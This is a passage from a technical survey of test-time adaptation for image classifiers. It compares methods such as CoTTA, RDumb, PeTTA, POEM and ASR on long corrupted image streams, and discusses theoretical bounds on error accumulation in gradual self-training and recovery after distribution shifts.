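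SAR² (the extended method) applies both penalties to class centroids, which it keeps in a bank and updates slowly. If the correlation penalty were applied to single images instead, it could push apart features that belong together during a run of cars. The bank also supplies centroids for classes missing from the current batch, so the method no longer treats a batch of only cars as a bias towards cars. The centroids still depend on predicted labels. Niu and colleagues report that SAR² was 21.9 points more accurate than SAR on a continuous stream with imbalanced classes, using a ResNet-50 with group normalisation.

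Later tests of the original SAR only partly support its stability. Sójka and colleagues found that SAR, with 64 images per batch, was more accurate than the source model on all five of their long streams. But Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, cycled 20 times through four difficult domains of ImageNet-D109 and saw SAR's accuracy fall from 40.9% to 33.1%, barely above the source model's 32.5%.

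### Averaged teachers and restored weights

CoTTA is designed to keep the whole network close to a good state instead of selecting samples. Its teacher network averages its predictions over several altered copies of each image, and the student network learns to match that average. The teacher's weights then move 0.1% of the way towards the student's. In the version that Press and colleagues tested, CoTTA also resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their source values after each step.

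The chance that a given weight has never returned to its source value after $n$ steps is $0.999^n$.

| Steps | Length of stream at 64 images per batch | Chance of no restoration |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | One CIFAR-10-C corruption | 85% |
| 693 | 25 minutes of video | 50% |
| 2,355 | All 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions | 9.5% |
| 11,719 | All 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, 750,000 images | 0.0008% |

On a long stream, restoration has returned nearly every weight to its source value at least once, most recently about 1,000 steps ago on average. If every update moved a weight by the same amount in the same direction, restoration would limit its average displacement to about 1,000 steps' worth of updates. This limit helps only if the network can tolerate 1,000 steps of bad updates.

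The same power appears in the teacher. Writing $\beta=0.999$ for the share of its old weights that the teacher keeps at each step, Sójka and colleagues expand its weights after $n$ steps as

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n=\beta^n\theta_0+(1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^n\beta^{n-i}\,\theta^{\text{student}}_i .$$

After 2,355 steps, the source model's direct share of the teacher is 9.5%, and the rest comes from past students. If those students learned from wrong labels, their errors carry over to the teacher, which then produces worse labels for the next student. Slow averaging delays this feedback loop but doesn't prevent it.

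Sójka and colleagues tested the argument by freezing the teacher at its source weights and taking the final predictions from the student. They first used two losses without the other safeguards of their original methods. CoTTA's consistency loss makes the student match the teacher. A contrastive loss pulls together the features of two altered copies of an image and pushes apart those of different images. The table gives accuracy.

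| | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Consistency, averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency, frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive, averaged teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive, frozen teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

After one pass, the teachers perform about equally well. Over 20 passes, the averaged teacher loses most of what it gained, or more. The student can still learn from a frozen teacher because the two receive differently altered copies of each image. The frozen teacher also makes mistakes, but they do not get worse as the student changes.

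Freezing the teacher also limits how far the student can adapt. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, freezing it lowered the accuracy of full CoTTA from 52.8% to 35.4%. An even slower teacher, with $\beta=0.9999$, did better than a frozen one over 20 passes but much worse over 100. The best rate therefore depends on the length of the stream, which an operator rarely knows.

On average over all five long streams, with 64 images per batch, a frozen teacher raised CoTTA's accuracy from 42.7% to 45.1% and RoTTA's from 38.1% to 46.1%. Both remained below the 46.4% reached with batch statistics alone and no learning. Stability alone is thus a modest achievement, since a method that learns nothing is also stable. AdaContrast, which supplied the contrastive loss, reached 50.4% with a frozen teacher, and RDumb reached 53.3%. With ten images per batch, AdaContrast with a frozen teacher had the best average,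 48.8%, compared with 46.2% for RDumb.

ROID keeps its link to the source model by averaging weights after every update:

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-w)\,\theta+w\,\theta_0 .$$

If $w$ is 1%, for example, and every step pushes a weight by the same amount in the same direction, the weight moves no further than 99 steps' worth from its source value. Random restoration resets a few weights fully to their source values, whereas ROID moves all adapted weights back a little at each step. ROID's diversity weighting also varies gradually instead of using a threshold, as EATA's redundancy filter does.

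ROID's error hardly changed over 20 passes through the recurring streams of Hoang and colleagues. It stayed near 62% on ImageNet-C, below the source model's 82.0%, and near 73% on CIFAR-10-C, above the source model's 43.5%. Weight averaging limits damage that builds up over time but cannot prevent the damage that biased batch statistics do to each batch separately, which probably explains the high error on CIFAR-10-C.

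### Periodic resets

RDumb uses EATA's two filters but not its penalty, and restores all source weights every 1,000 steps. Press and colleagues designed it as a baseline to test whether more elaborate safeguards were worthwhile. They compared it with earlier methods on CCC, which has three levels of difficulty. Each figure is the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 over nine streams.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
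|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Among the earlier methods that learn during use, only EATA stayed more accurate than the source model at every difficulty level. CoTTA did worse than the source model even on the easy streams, although on the much shorter ImageNet-C sequence it had reached 34.0% accuracy against the source model's 18.0%. RDumb also did worse than the source model when used with a Swin transformer on the hard streams, with 8.0% accuracy against 9.3%.

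A comparison with CoTTA suggests why a full reset works. CoTTA restores each weight about once every 1,000 steps on average, as often as RDumb does. But when CoTTA restores a weight, the other weights and the teacher still contain accumulated errors, and later updates can undo the restoration. RDumb restores all the weights at once, which returns the network to a state its developers have tested. The two methods also use different losses, so this may not fully explain the gap between them.

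Resets do little harm here because ETA learns quickly. On corruptions held out from the main tests, it reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and its accuracy then declined more slowly than it had risen. At 30 frames a second, 200 steps take about seven minutes and a full interval of 1,000 steps takes about 36 minutes.

Press and colleagues chose the interval on labelled images with those held-out corruptions:

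| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |

Any interval from 500 to 2,000 steps works nearly as well on this stream. But the interval must be longer than the method takes to adapt and shorter than it takes to fail, and both times depend on the method and the stream. When classes are strongly correlated, batch statistics are wrong from the first batch, so no interval can help. With smaller batches, the same number of steps also covers fewer images.

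### How two classes merge

Hoang and colleagues analysed collapse in a model simple enough for a proof. Each sample is a single number drawn from one of two normal distributions, with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The classifier starts with the correct means and assigns each sample to the more likely class. It then moves its estimate of each mean towards the samples it has assigned to that class, with an averaging rate of $\alpha$.

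Let $e_t$ be the share of samples labelled class 0 that really belong to class 1, $p_0$ the true share of class 0, and $D=|\mu_0-\mu_1|$. If $d_t$ is the distance between the estimated mean of class 0 and the true mean of class 1, then

$$d_t-d_{t-1}\le\alpha\,p_0\left(D-\frac{d_{t-1}}{1-e_t}\right).$$

When the right-hand side is negative, class 0 has to move towards class 1. At the start $d=D$, so any positive error rate starts this movement.

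With means of 0 and 2, equal class shares, $\alpha=0.05$ and an error rate of 10%, the bracket is $2-2/0.9=-0.22$, and the distance shrinks by at least 0.0056 per step. If the error rate stayed at 10%, the bracket would reach zero at a distance of 1.8, with the estimated mean only 0.2 away from the correct value. The model collapses only if the error rate rises. It does rise as the estimated mean drifts, because the boundary between the classes moves with the mean and more samples of class 1 receive the label 0. In the end, class 0 covers all the data, with a mean of 1 and an error rate of 50%.

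In a simulation with 6,000 samples, Hoang and colleagues flipped 10% of the correct labels for class 1 at each step, and the two classes merged as predicted. Without the flips, the classifier remained accurate. The distributions never changed, so a model can collapse without any new shift if its labels are bad enough. However, because the researchers introduced the errors themselves, the experiment provides little evidence of how often a real network makes enough errors to collapse.

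The formula also implies that classes close together are more at risk. In the CIFAR-10-C test, RoTTA eventually labelled almost every animal a deer and most vehicles an aeroplane. The source model's features for the merged classes tended to be similar.

### PeTTA's adaptive response

An operator cannot measure $e_t$ without labels, so PeTTA, the method that Hoang and colleagues derived from this analysis, monitors how far the features have moved. It keeps a running mean of the features for each predicted class and compares it with the mean on training data. If $m_y$ is the distance between the two for class $y$, scaled by the spread of the training features, the drift score is

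$$r_y=1-e^{-m_y^2}.$$

The score is 0 for no drift and approaches 1 as the features move away. PeTTA averages it over the classes predicted in the current batch and uses the result $r$ to set two quantities:

$$\lambda_t=r\,\lambda_0,\qquad \alpha_t=(1-r)\,\alpha_0 .$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights away from the source model, and $\alpha_t$ is the rate at which the teacher follows the student. With $r=0.8$ and $\alpha_0=0.1\%$, the teacher moves only 0.02% of the way towards the student at each step. PeTTA also adds an anchor loss, which pulls the student's predictions towards those of the source model on the same images. It takes its memory and normalisation from RoTTA.

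The next table gives the average error on the first and last of 20 passes, with correlated classes.

| | CIFAR-10-C, first | CIFAR-10-C, last | ImageNet-C, first | ImageNet-C, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| EATA | 81.6% | 89.4% | 60.4% | 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 18.0% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| RDumb | 31.1% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
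| PeTTA | 24.3% | 23.0% | 65.3% | 60.2% |

PeTTA improved slightly between the first pass and the last on both datasets. TRIBE had lower error than PeTTA on CIFAR-10-C throughout, although its error was slowly rising.

The anchor loss seems to account for much of the improvement. With neither the anchor loss nor the weight penalty, average error on ImageNet-C was 93.4%. The anchor loss alone reduced this to 68.1%, and the complete method reduced it to 60.5%. A weight penalty of fixed strength barely reduced the error, to between 92.5% and 92.9%. The anchor loss result agrees with the frozen-teacher experiments of Sójka and colleagues, which also use the source model's predictions as a fixed reference.

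RDumb's figures in this table need caution. Hoang and colleagues describe it as resetting after every 1,000 images, but the original version by Press and colleagues resets after every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. It also uses batch statistics, which gave about 75% error on similar CIFAR-10-C streams, so the 31% here probably comes from resetting a different base method.

PeTTA's results vary even more between studies. On CCC streams where the unadapted source model had about 17% accuracy, Hoang and colleagues measured 36% for PeTTA, Lim and colleagues measured 22.6%, and Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4%, which is worse than not adapting at all. The tests may have used different settings and presented the classes differently, but anyone deploying PeTTA would face the same uncertainty.

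### Betting on a change in entropy

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses a statistical test to decide how much to adapt. The method first records the distribution of the source model's prediction entropies on unlabelled images similar to the training data. During use, it converts the entropy of each new prediction to its rank $u_j$ in that distribution, so a rank of 0.9 means the entropy is higher than 90% of the recorded values. As long as nothing has changed, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

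The test works like a game with toy money. It starts with a wealth of $W_0=1$ and bets on whether the next rank will be above or below 0.5:

$$W_j=W_{j-1}\big[1+s_j\,(u_j-0.5)\big].$$

The stake $s_j$ lies between −2 and 2 and may depend only on earlier images. If the ranks are evenly spread, no strategy can raise the expected wealth, and by Ville's inequality the chance that wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs. If fog instead makes the network less certain and every rank is 0.8, then with a stake of 1, wealth grows by 30% per image and passes 100 after 18 images.

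Their method, POEM, uses the same bets to choose a target entropy for each image. In the ideal case, an image at the 30th percentile of the current entropies gets the 30th percentile of the training entropies as its target. The loss is half the squared difference between the actual entropy and the target, so it can raise entropy as well as lower it. If the network becomes overconfident, the ranks fall towards 0 and the loss pushes the entropies back up.

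Bar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two normal distributions centred on −1 and +1. Entropy minimisation moves the boundary until the classifier gives every sample the same label, even when the test data match the training data. Without a shift, entropy matching barely moves the boundary. When all the data shift by 1, entropy matching moves the boundary with them and practically restores the original accuracy.

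In a correlated stream, the entropies can also change because the mix of classes changes. If a network is less sure about pedestrians than about cars, a crowded street raises the average entropy even if pedestrians and cars look the same as before. POEM would treat this as a shift and make the network too confident about pedestrians. Matching entropies also doesn't guarantee correct labels, since a network's predictions can have the expected entropy and still be wrong.

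### Resets when conditions return

A reset removes useful adaptation along with the errors, which does the most harm when earlier conditions return. Lim and colleagues tested recurring conditions by taking the four ImageNet-C corruptions on which the source model had less than 10% accuracy and repeating them 20 times. They combined ROID with three other safeguards, including RDumb's periodic reset and their own method, ASR (Adaptive and Selective Reset).

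The third, ReservoirTTA, keeps several adapted models instead of one. It groups incoming images by visual style, sends each group to the model that has adapted to similar images, and starts a new model when a new style appears. In principle, a model adapted to fog can stay unchanged while the incoming images show snow.

| Accuracy | First pass | Last pass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 35.3% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
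| ROID with periodic resets | 35.6% | 35.8% | 37.2% |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 31.5% | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| ROID with ASR | 35.7% | 43.0% | 41.6% |

With periodic resets, the network gained almost nothing between the first pass and the last. ReservoirTTA improved with repetition, but it started lower than plain ROID and did not overtake it. This may be because each of its models receives only part of the updates. ReservoirTTA helped more with ETA, a less stable base method. On CCC, it raised ETA's accuracy from 19.0% to 42.0% at the medium level, but only from 0.3% to 1.2% at the hard level, where the source model scored 1.3%.

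ASR decides when to reset the network and how much of it to reset. It averages the network's raw class scores over the batch, turns them into probabilities, and measures how concentrated these are on a few classes. When the concentration exceeds its running average, ASR restores source weights, starting with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The further the concentration exceeds the average, the more layers ASR restores. A penalty then pulls important weights towards values accumulated before the reset, which preserves some of the earlier adaptation.

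On the hard level of CCC, ROID's accuracy was 12.5% on its own, 15.4% with periodic resets and 22.2% with ASR. Whether a given reset interval helps can depend on how long each corruption lasts, which Lim and colleagues varied in a smaller test. With the original fixed durations, periodic resets raised ROID's accuracy on the hard streams from 9.6% to 14.0%. With random durations, they lowered it slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

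These results come from the paper that introduced ASR. The method's settings were tuned on a small part of CCC-Hard, the benchmark on which it gained most. When only the timing of resets varied, accuracy on the hard streams was 17.2% with a fixed schedule and 21.4% with the adaptive one. The fixed schedule reset only every 20,000 steps, 20 times less often than RDumb, which may explain part of the difference. The paper's figures for older methods also differ from earlier ones. It reports 0.8% accuracy for EATA on CCC-Hard, below the source model, while Press and colleagues reported 8.7%.

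A detector that looks for concentrated predictions could mistake a long run of one class, such as cars in a traffic jam, for a collapse. ASR compares each batch with a running average, which rises during such a run and makes further resets less likely. Lim and colleagues also found that lowering the threshold, which causes more false alarms, improved accuracy in one test. They argue that interrupting a biased update helps even when the network has not collapsed. On an ImageNet-C stream with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, ASR had 49.1% accuracy and ROID had 48.3%. With 1,000 classes, that concentration still gives varied batches, so the test is much milder than a driving video that shows the same lorry for two minutes.

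## Gradual change and the limits on recovery

Resets and penalties keep a network close to the source model, which is a disadvantage if the inputs drift so far that no nearby model can classify them. When the drift is slow, a network can sometimes follow it in many small steps. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a limit on how much error builds up over these steps and found cases where adapting in small steps succeeds but adapting in one large step fails.

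### Gradual self-training

Gradual self-training needs labels only for the source data. It then works through a sequence of unlabelled domains, each a little further from the source than the last, and repeats two operations:

1. The current classifier assigns a pseudo-label to every image in the next domain.
2. The algorithm trains a new classifier on those pseudo-labels, and this becomes the current classifier.

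The one-channel example shows why the size of the steps matters. Classes A and B have means of +1 and −1, the boundary is at 0, and bad weather eventually adds 3. If the weather adds 3 at once, the classifier labels practically everything A and learns almost nothing about B from retraining on those labels. Suppose instead that the change comes in equal steps, and after each step the classifier labels a large balanced sample and moves its boundary to the midpoint between the averages of the values it labelled A and B.

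| Number of steps | Added per step | Error when the last step arrives | Error after retraining on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 47% | 24% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 19% | 5.1% |
| 12 | 0.25 | 4.9% | 2.5% |

The lowest possible error is 2.3%. With 12 steps, about 95% of the pseudo-labels are correct at each step, so the boundary never lags far behind changes in the weather.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data from two drifting Gaussian classes, on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, and on American high-school portraits, which the network classifies by gender. The labelled portraits date from 1905 to 1935, the unlabelled intermediate ones from 1935 to 1969, and the target ones from 1969 to 1973. The table gives accuracy on the target domain.

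| | Gaussian data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data together | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

On the digits, the intermediate images helped little until the network learned from them in order. This setting is easier than a live stream, however, because the network could train repeatedly on a whole stored domain, whereas test-time adaptation usually takes one gradient step per batch and then discards the batch.

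The method also depends on regularisation and on hard pseudo-labels, which name a single class. In a separate test on the digits, accuracy was 83.8% with both. It fell to 45.8% without regularisation and to 44.1% with soft labels, which keep the network's probabilities. Without regularisation, a classifier can fit its own labels better just by scaling up its scores, which changes none of its predictions. More data did not solve this, as accuracy with 20,000 images per step was 87.4% with regularisation and 55.1% without it.

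A network can't learn from soft labels it has just produced because its output already matches them exactly. Tent avoids this problem because its gradient also passes through the probabilities that serve as targets. Teacher-student methods avoid it by taking their targets from a different set of weights or a differently altered image.

### Why the error bound grows with the number of steps

The proof covers only linear classifiers and assumes that, in every domain, some linear classifier separates most of the data with a margin of $1/R$. Between neighbouring domains, the images of each class may move only a distance $s$ smaller than this margin. Kumar and colleagues measure this movement by the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which is the furthest any image moves when one distribution is rearranged into the next so that the longest move is as short as possible. They also assume that class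 frequencies never change, which rules out the runs of one class found in correlated streams.

If $\ell_t$ is the loss after step $t$, $\ell^*$ the lowest loss that a classifier of this kind can reach on the new domain, and $n$ the number of images per step, then with high probability

$$\ell_{t+1}\le\frac{2}{1-sR}\,\ell_t+\ell^*+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Here $O$ leaves out constant factors. Wrong pseudo-labels count twice in this bound, because the new classifier may reproduce them and because they may pull it away from a better solution. The factor multiplying $\ell_t$ is therefore at least 2, however small the step. With unlimited data and a source loss of 0.001, the resulting bound exceeds 1, the highest possible loss, after nine steps.

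Kumar and colleagues also constructed a sequence of domains on which the loss grows exponentially, even with unlimited data. A better guarantee therefore needs stronger assumptions. If the distribution never changes, the loss grows at most linearly with the number of rounds. With unlimited data, the method can find the best classifier at every step if each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the shifts are small and the starting classifier is good. Even then, the unlabelled loss has several local minima, so the proof restricts each update to nearby weights.

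Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential growth with a sum. For $T$ steps with an average Wasserstein distance of $\Delta$ between neighbouring domains,

$$\ell_T\le\ell_0+O\!\left(T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ also leaves out logarithms. They assume that both the classifier and the loss change smoothly with the input. If the images move a short distance, the loss of any such classifier can then rise only in proportion, and these increases add up along the path instead of multiplying.

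That argument also applies to a source model that never adapts. Its loss on the target is at most the source loss plus a constant times the distance between source and target, and this distance cannot exceed the path length $T\Delta$. The bound therefore shows that the damage from gradual self-training is limited, but it does not explain why gradual self-training beat the source model by 56 points on the rotated digits.

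Kumar and colleagues' experiments also raise a problem with how this theory measures distance. In one test, they kept the source and target digits but changed the data between them. At each of 20 steps, they replaced another 5% of the nearly upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Gradual self-training then had only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as self-training on the target alone. The theory of Wang, Li and Zhao allows several Wasserstein distances, including the average distance images have to move. By that average, replacing 5% of the digits is a small step, and the 20 steps form the shortest possible path. The Wasserstein-infinity distance counts each replacement as a large step because some digits have to turn by about 55 degrees, which fits the low accuracy.

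The distinction also applies to benchmarks. CCC changes the corruption gradually from one image to the next, while BECoTTA changes the proportions of two kinds of image at its domain boundaries, as in the unsuccessful digit test.

The 2022 bound also suggests that there is a best number of steps, since its last term falls as $T$ grows while the others rise. Wang, Li and Zhao found that error first fell and then rose as they increased the number of steps on two modified digit datasets, the portraits and a table of forest data. The bound cannot be used to calculate the best number, though, because its minimum lies below one step when all hidden factors are set to 1.

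*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) recommends constructing intermediate domains along the shortest path from source to target. The images from a camera instead change with the weather, which may take a longer path or return to earlier conditions. Later work on gradual domain adaptation, such as *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) and *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), still uses self-training.

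### Slow change over a long run

Wang, Fink and colleagues tested CoTTA on the gradual stream described earlier, in which each corruption's severity rises from 1 to 5 and falls back to 1. The table compares average errors on that stream, taken over ten orderings of the corruptions, with average errors on the usual abrupt stream at severity 5.

| | Abrupt stream | Gradual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 24.8% |
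| Batch statistics | 20.4% | 13.7% |
| Tent | 20.7% | 30.7% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 10.4% |

The gradual stream also has milder damage, so it is fairer to compare results with the source model's error on each stream. CoTTA removed 63% of that error on the abrupt stream and 58% on the gradual one. *Dynamic Prompt Allocation and Tuning for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) used the same severity schedule, and every method it tested did better than at constant severity 5.

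In the 2022 test, Tent did worse on the gradual stream than on the abrupt one, and worse than no adaptation, even though the images were easier. The length of the stream is a likely reason. The schedule has nine severity levels per corruption, so if each level used all 10,000 images, the gradual stream was nine times as long. Tent had already begun to deteriorate on the shorter, abrupt stream. Its error was lower than that of batch statistics on the first three corruptions, but by the twelfth, contrast, it was 20.3%, compared with 12.6% for batch statistics. Resetting Tent at the start of each corruption, which requires knowing where each one begins, reduced its average error from 20.7% to 18.6%.

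Slow change limits the error that one step can add, but errors can still accumulate because the number of steps is not limited. This is consistent with the failures that Press and colleagues saw on CCC, which also changes smoothly, and with the analysis behind PeTTA, where the model collapses even though the data does not shift.

Resets stop this build-up, but they also discard the small steps that brought the network to its current state. On the portraits from 1969 to 1973, for example, a reset would return the network to 75.3% accuracy, and self-training from there would recover less than two points. Sójka and colleagues saw RDumb's accuracy drop sharply immediately after its resets. RDumb soon recovers on the usual corruption benchmarks because its base method can adapt directly from the source model.

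### Recovery time and dependence between samples

Average error does not show how long a network performs badly after a shift. Zhou, Yang and colleagues, in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, measure this with a recovery time. They compare the network's weights $\theta_t$ with reference weights $\theta_t^*$, which have the lowest unlabelled loss $\psi$ within a fixed distance of the source model. The excess loss is the difference in true loss,

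$$E_t=\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(\theta_t^*).$$

The reference is the network near the source model with the lowest unlabelled loss. A network that reaches this minimum entropy counts as fully recovered, even if it is a poor classifier.

Suppose the distribution shifts once and then stays constant. For a target excess loss $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $q$, the recovery time is

$$\tau(\varepsilon,q)=\min\{t:\ P(E_u>\varepsilon)\le q\ \text{ for every } u\ge t\}.$$

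A recovery time of 100 with $q=0.05$ means that from step 100 onwards, the chance of missing the target is at most 5% at each step.

To extend this idea to a changing stream, Zhou and colleagues assume that its total drift is finite. They write the drift as

$$V=\sum_t W_1(P_t,P_{t+1}),$$

where $W_1$ is the average distance that samples have to move between two distributions. Their analysis approximates a gradual change with a staircase. It keeps one distribution as an anchor until the current one is more than $D/2$ away, then counts a shift and takes the current distribution as the new anchor. This gives at most $2V/D$ shifts, rounded up. A total drift of 6 and a resolution $D$ of 0.8, for instance, give at most 15. Abrupt shifts fit the same scheme, but $D$ must be at least twice the largest single jump.

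They also assume that dependence between samples fades. Knowing the past can change the probability of any event $i$ samples later by at most $m^i$, where $m$ is at least 0 and below 1. With $m=0.25$, the limit is 25 percentage points one sample later and about 0.1 points five samples later.

Dependence makes the average gradient of a batch noisier. If the gradient of a single image has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $B$ independent images has variance $\sigma^2/B$. For dependent images, the covariance between two gradients $i$ places apart is at most $2\sigma^2m^{i/2}$. Adding these terms over the batch gives a variance of at most

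$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\left(1+4\sum_{i\ge1}m^{i/2}\right)=\frac{C\sigma^2}{B},\qquad C=1+\frac{4\sqrt m}{1-\sqrt m}.$$

The effective batch size is therefore $B/C$. With $m=0.25$, $C$ is 5 and a batch of 64 counts as 12.8 independent images. With $m=0.81$, $C$ is 37 and the same batch counts as 1.7.

The formula underestimates the effective batch size when runs are long. If the dependence is still 0.5 after 100 frames, $m$ must be at least 0.993. This makes $C$ about 1,150 and gives a batch of 64 an effective size of 0.06. An effective size below 1 would mean that the average of 64 gradients is noisier than a single gradient, which is impossible.

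### Lower and upper bounds on recovery time

The bounds use the alignment $a$ between the gradients of the unlabelled and true losses. Zhou and colleagues assume that near the source model

$$\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle\ge a\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2-\zeta,\qquad a>0,$$

where $\zeta$ allows for some bias in the unlabelled loss. For any method that learns only from noisy gradients of that loss, they prove that

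$$\tau\ge\Omega\!\left(\frac{C}{B}\cdot\frac{1}{a\left(\sqrt{\zeta+2a\varepsilon}+\sqrt\zeta\right)^2}\right).$$

$\Omega$ leaves out constant factors, as $O$ does. Without bias, the bound simplifies to $\Omega\big(C/(Ba^2\varepsilon)\big)$.

The proof considers two possible distributions after the shift, with different best weights. An algorithm can reach the target in both cases only if it can tell them apart, and it receives only one noisy gradient per batch. The average gradients differ in proportion to $a$, and the noise has variance $C\sigma^2/B$. The number of batches needed to detect a difference grows with the noise variance and falls with the square of the difference, which is why $a$ appears squared.

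For a simple method that takes one gradient step per batch, Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound:

$$\tau\le O\!\left(\frac{C}{Ba^2\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{D+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Halving the alignment quadruples the recovery time in this bound, while halving the target excess loss roughly doubles it. Doubling the batch size halves the number of batches but not the time in seconds, since each batch takes twice as long to fill. The size of the shift matters much less. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, increasing $D$ from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by only 1.9.

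The upper bound holds only if gradient noise is large enough and $\zeta$ is small compared with the target excess loss. It also requires a learning rate chosen from $a$, $C$ and other quantities that an operator would not know. Zhou and colleagues' theorem does not prove their claim that no algorithm can guarantee recovery if $\zeta$ is too large. They assume that the unlabelled loss has a single minimum near the source model and that its gradients are unbiased, so small enough steps will approach that minimum whatever $\zeta$ is. They measure excess loss from the same minimum, so the excess loss will approach zero. A large $\zeta$ means that the reference model itself may be poor.

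The lower bound does not apply to methods that use the images in other ways. A method that uses batch statistics, for example, can remove much of the error within the first batch, without any gradient step.

Zhou and colleagues checked the formulas in a one-dimensional simulation. The true loss was a parabola whose lowest point jumped from 0 to 3, and each update used a weakened gradient with a small fixed bias and random noise. The table shows the average number of steps, over 100 runs, needed to reach the target excess loss of 1.

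| Alignment $a$ | Batch size | Lower bound | Measured recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 59.0 | 322 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 15.6 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 4.1 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 65.2 | 323.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16.3 | 82 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 1.0 | 6 |

Increasing the alignment from 0.05 to 0.2 made recovery 17 times as fast, close to the predicted 16. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 16 had the same effect. The simulation did not test the effect of changing the target excess loss or of noise that is correlated between steps. Because it was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, it is more a test of the algebra than of how neural networks behave.

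### From one shift to a whole stream

If a network needs at most $\tau$ steps to recover from each of $S$ shifts in a stream of $T$ steps, the average chance of missing the target is at most

$$q+\frac{(S+1)\,\tau}{T}.$$

The extra 1 covers the time the network needs at the start of the stream. With 10,000 steps, 15 shifts, a recovery time of 100 and $q=0.05$, the bound is $0.05+16\times100/10{,}000=21\%$. At 30 frames a second and 64 images per batch, this stream lasts about six hours, and the network may spend up to an hour and a quarter of it above the target. The bound reaches 100% with 94 shifts and 156% with 150, and at these values it no longer limits the time spent above the target.

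The target $\varepsilon$ must exceed $\Lambda D$, where the constant $\Lambda$ converts distance between distributions into loss. A finer staircase, with a smaller $D$, allows a stricter target but has more shifts. In the example with a total drift of 6, halving $D$ to 0.4 allows up to 30 shifts and raises the bound from 21% to 36%, even if the recovery time stays at 100. Because $\varepsilon$ has this minimum, the bound on total excess loss grows in proportion to the length of the stream. Bounds on dynamic regret usually grow more slowly when the environment changes little.

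The condition on $\varepsilon$ means that the theorem guarantees little after an abrupt shift. By the inequalities in the paper's proof, a jump of size $J$ adds at most $2\Lambda J$ to the excess loss. Since $D$ must be at least $2J$, the target must be above $2\Lambda J$, so a network with no excess loss before the jump already meets the target immediately afterwards. The theorem is more informative about drift that accumulates over many small steps, but it assumes that the network recovers within $\tau$ on each stair while the real distribution keeps moving, which the upper bound for a single shift does not prove.

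### Correlation as noise and as bias

Zhou and colleagues assume that the unlabelled loss is strongly convex near the source model, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Whether entropy meets this assumption can depend on which classes are present. In the earlier two-class example of collapse, adaptation changes only an offset $b$. With balanced classes, the average entropy has a local minimum at $b=0$. With only A images, the entropy keeps falling as $b$ grows, so there is no minimum to recover to.

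A long run of cars fits the theory badly whether or not the distribution $P_t$ includes the temporary mix of classes. If it does, every new run is a shift, and 100 runs in 10,000 steps are enough to make the stream-level bound useless when recovery takes 100 steps. If $P_t$ is instead the balanced long-run distribution, the upper bound doesn't apply, because it requires gradients that are unbiased given the past. After several batches of cars, the next batch will probably contain cars too and push the weights in the same direction.

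The factor $C$ models correlation only as extra noise around the correct gradient. In the two-class example, however, batches of only A images keep raising $b$ until the network mislabels B images. Larger batches would not help, because the average gradient over any number of A images is the same.

The theory also treats the alignment $a$ as a fixed positive number, independent of the strength of the correlation. In the paper's ImageNet-C measurements, alignment fell as correlation increased and was negative on the most correlated stream, where neither bound applies.

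## Adapting transformers and vision-language models

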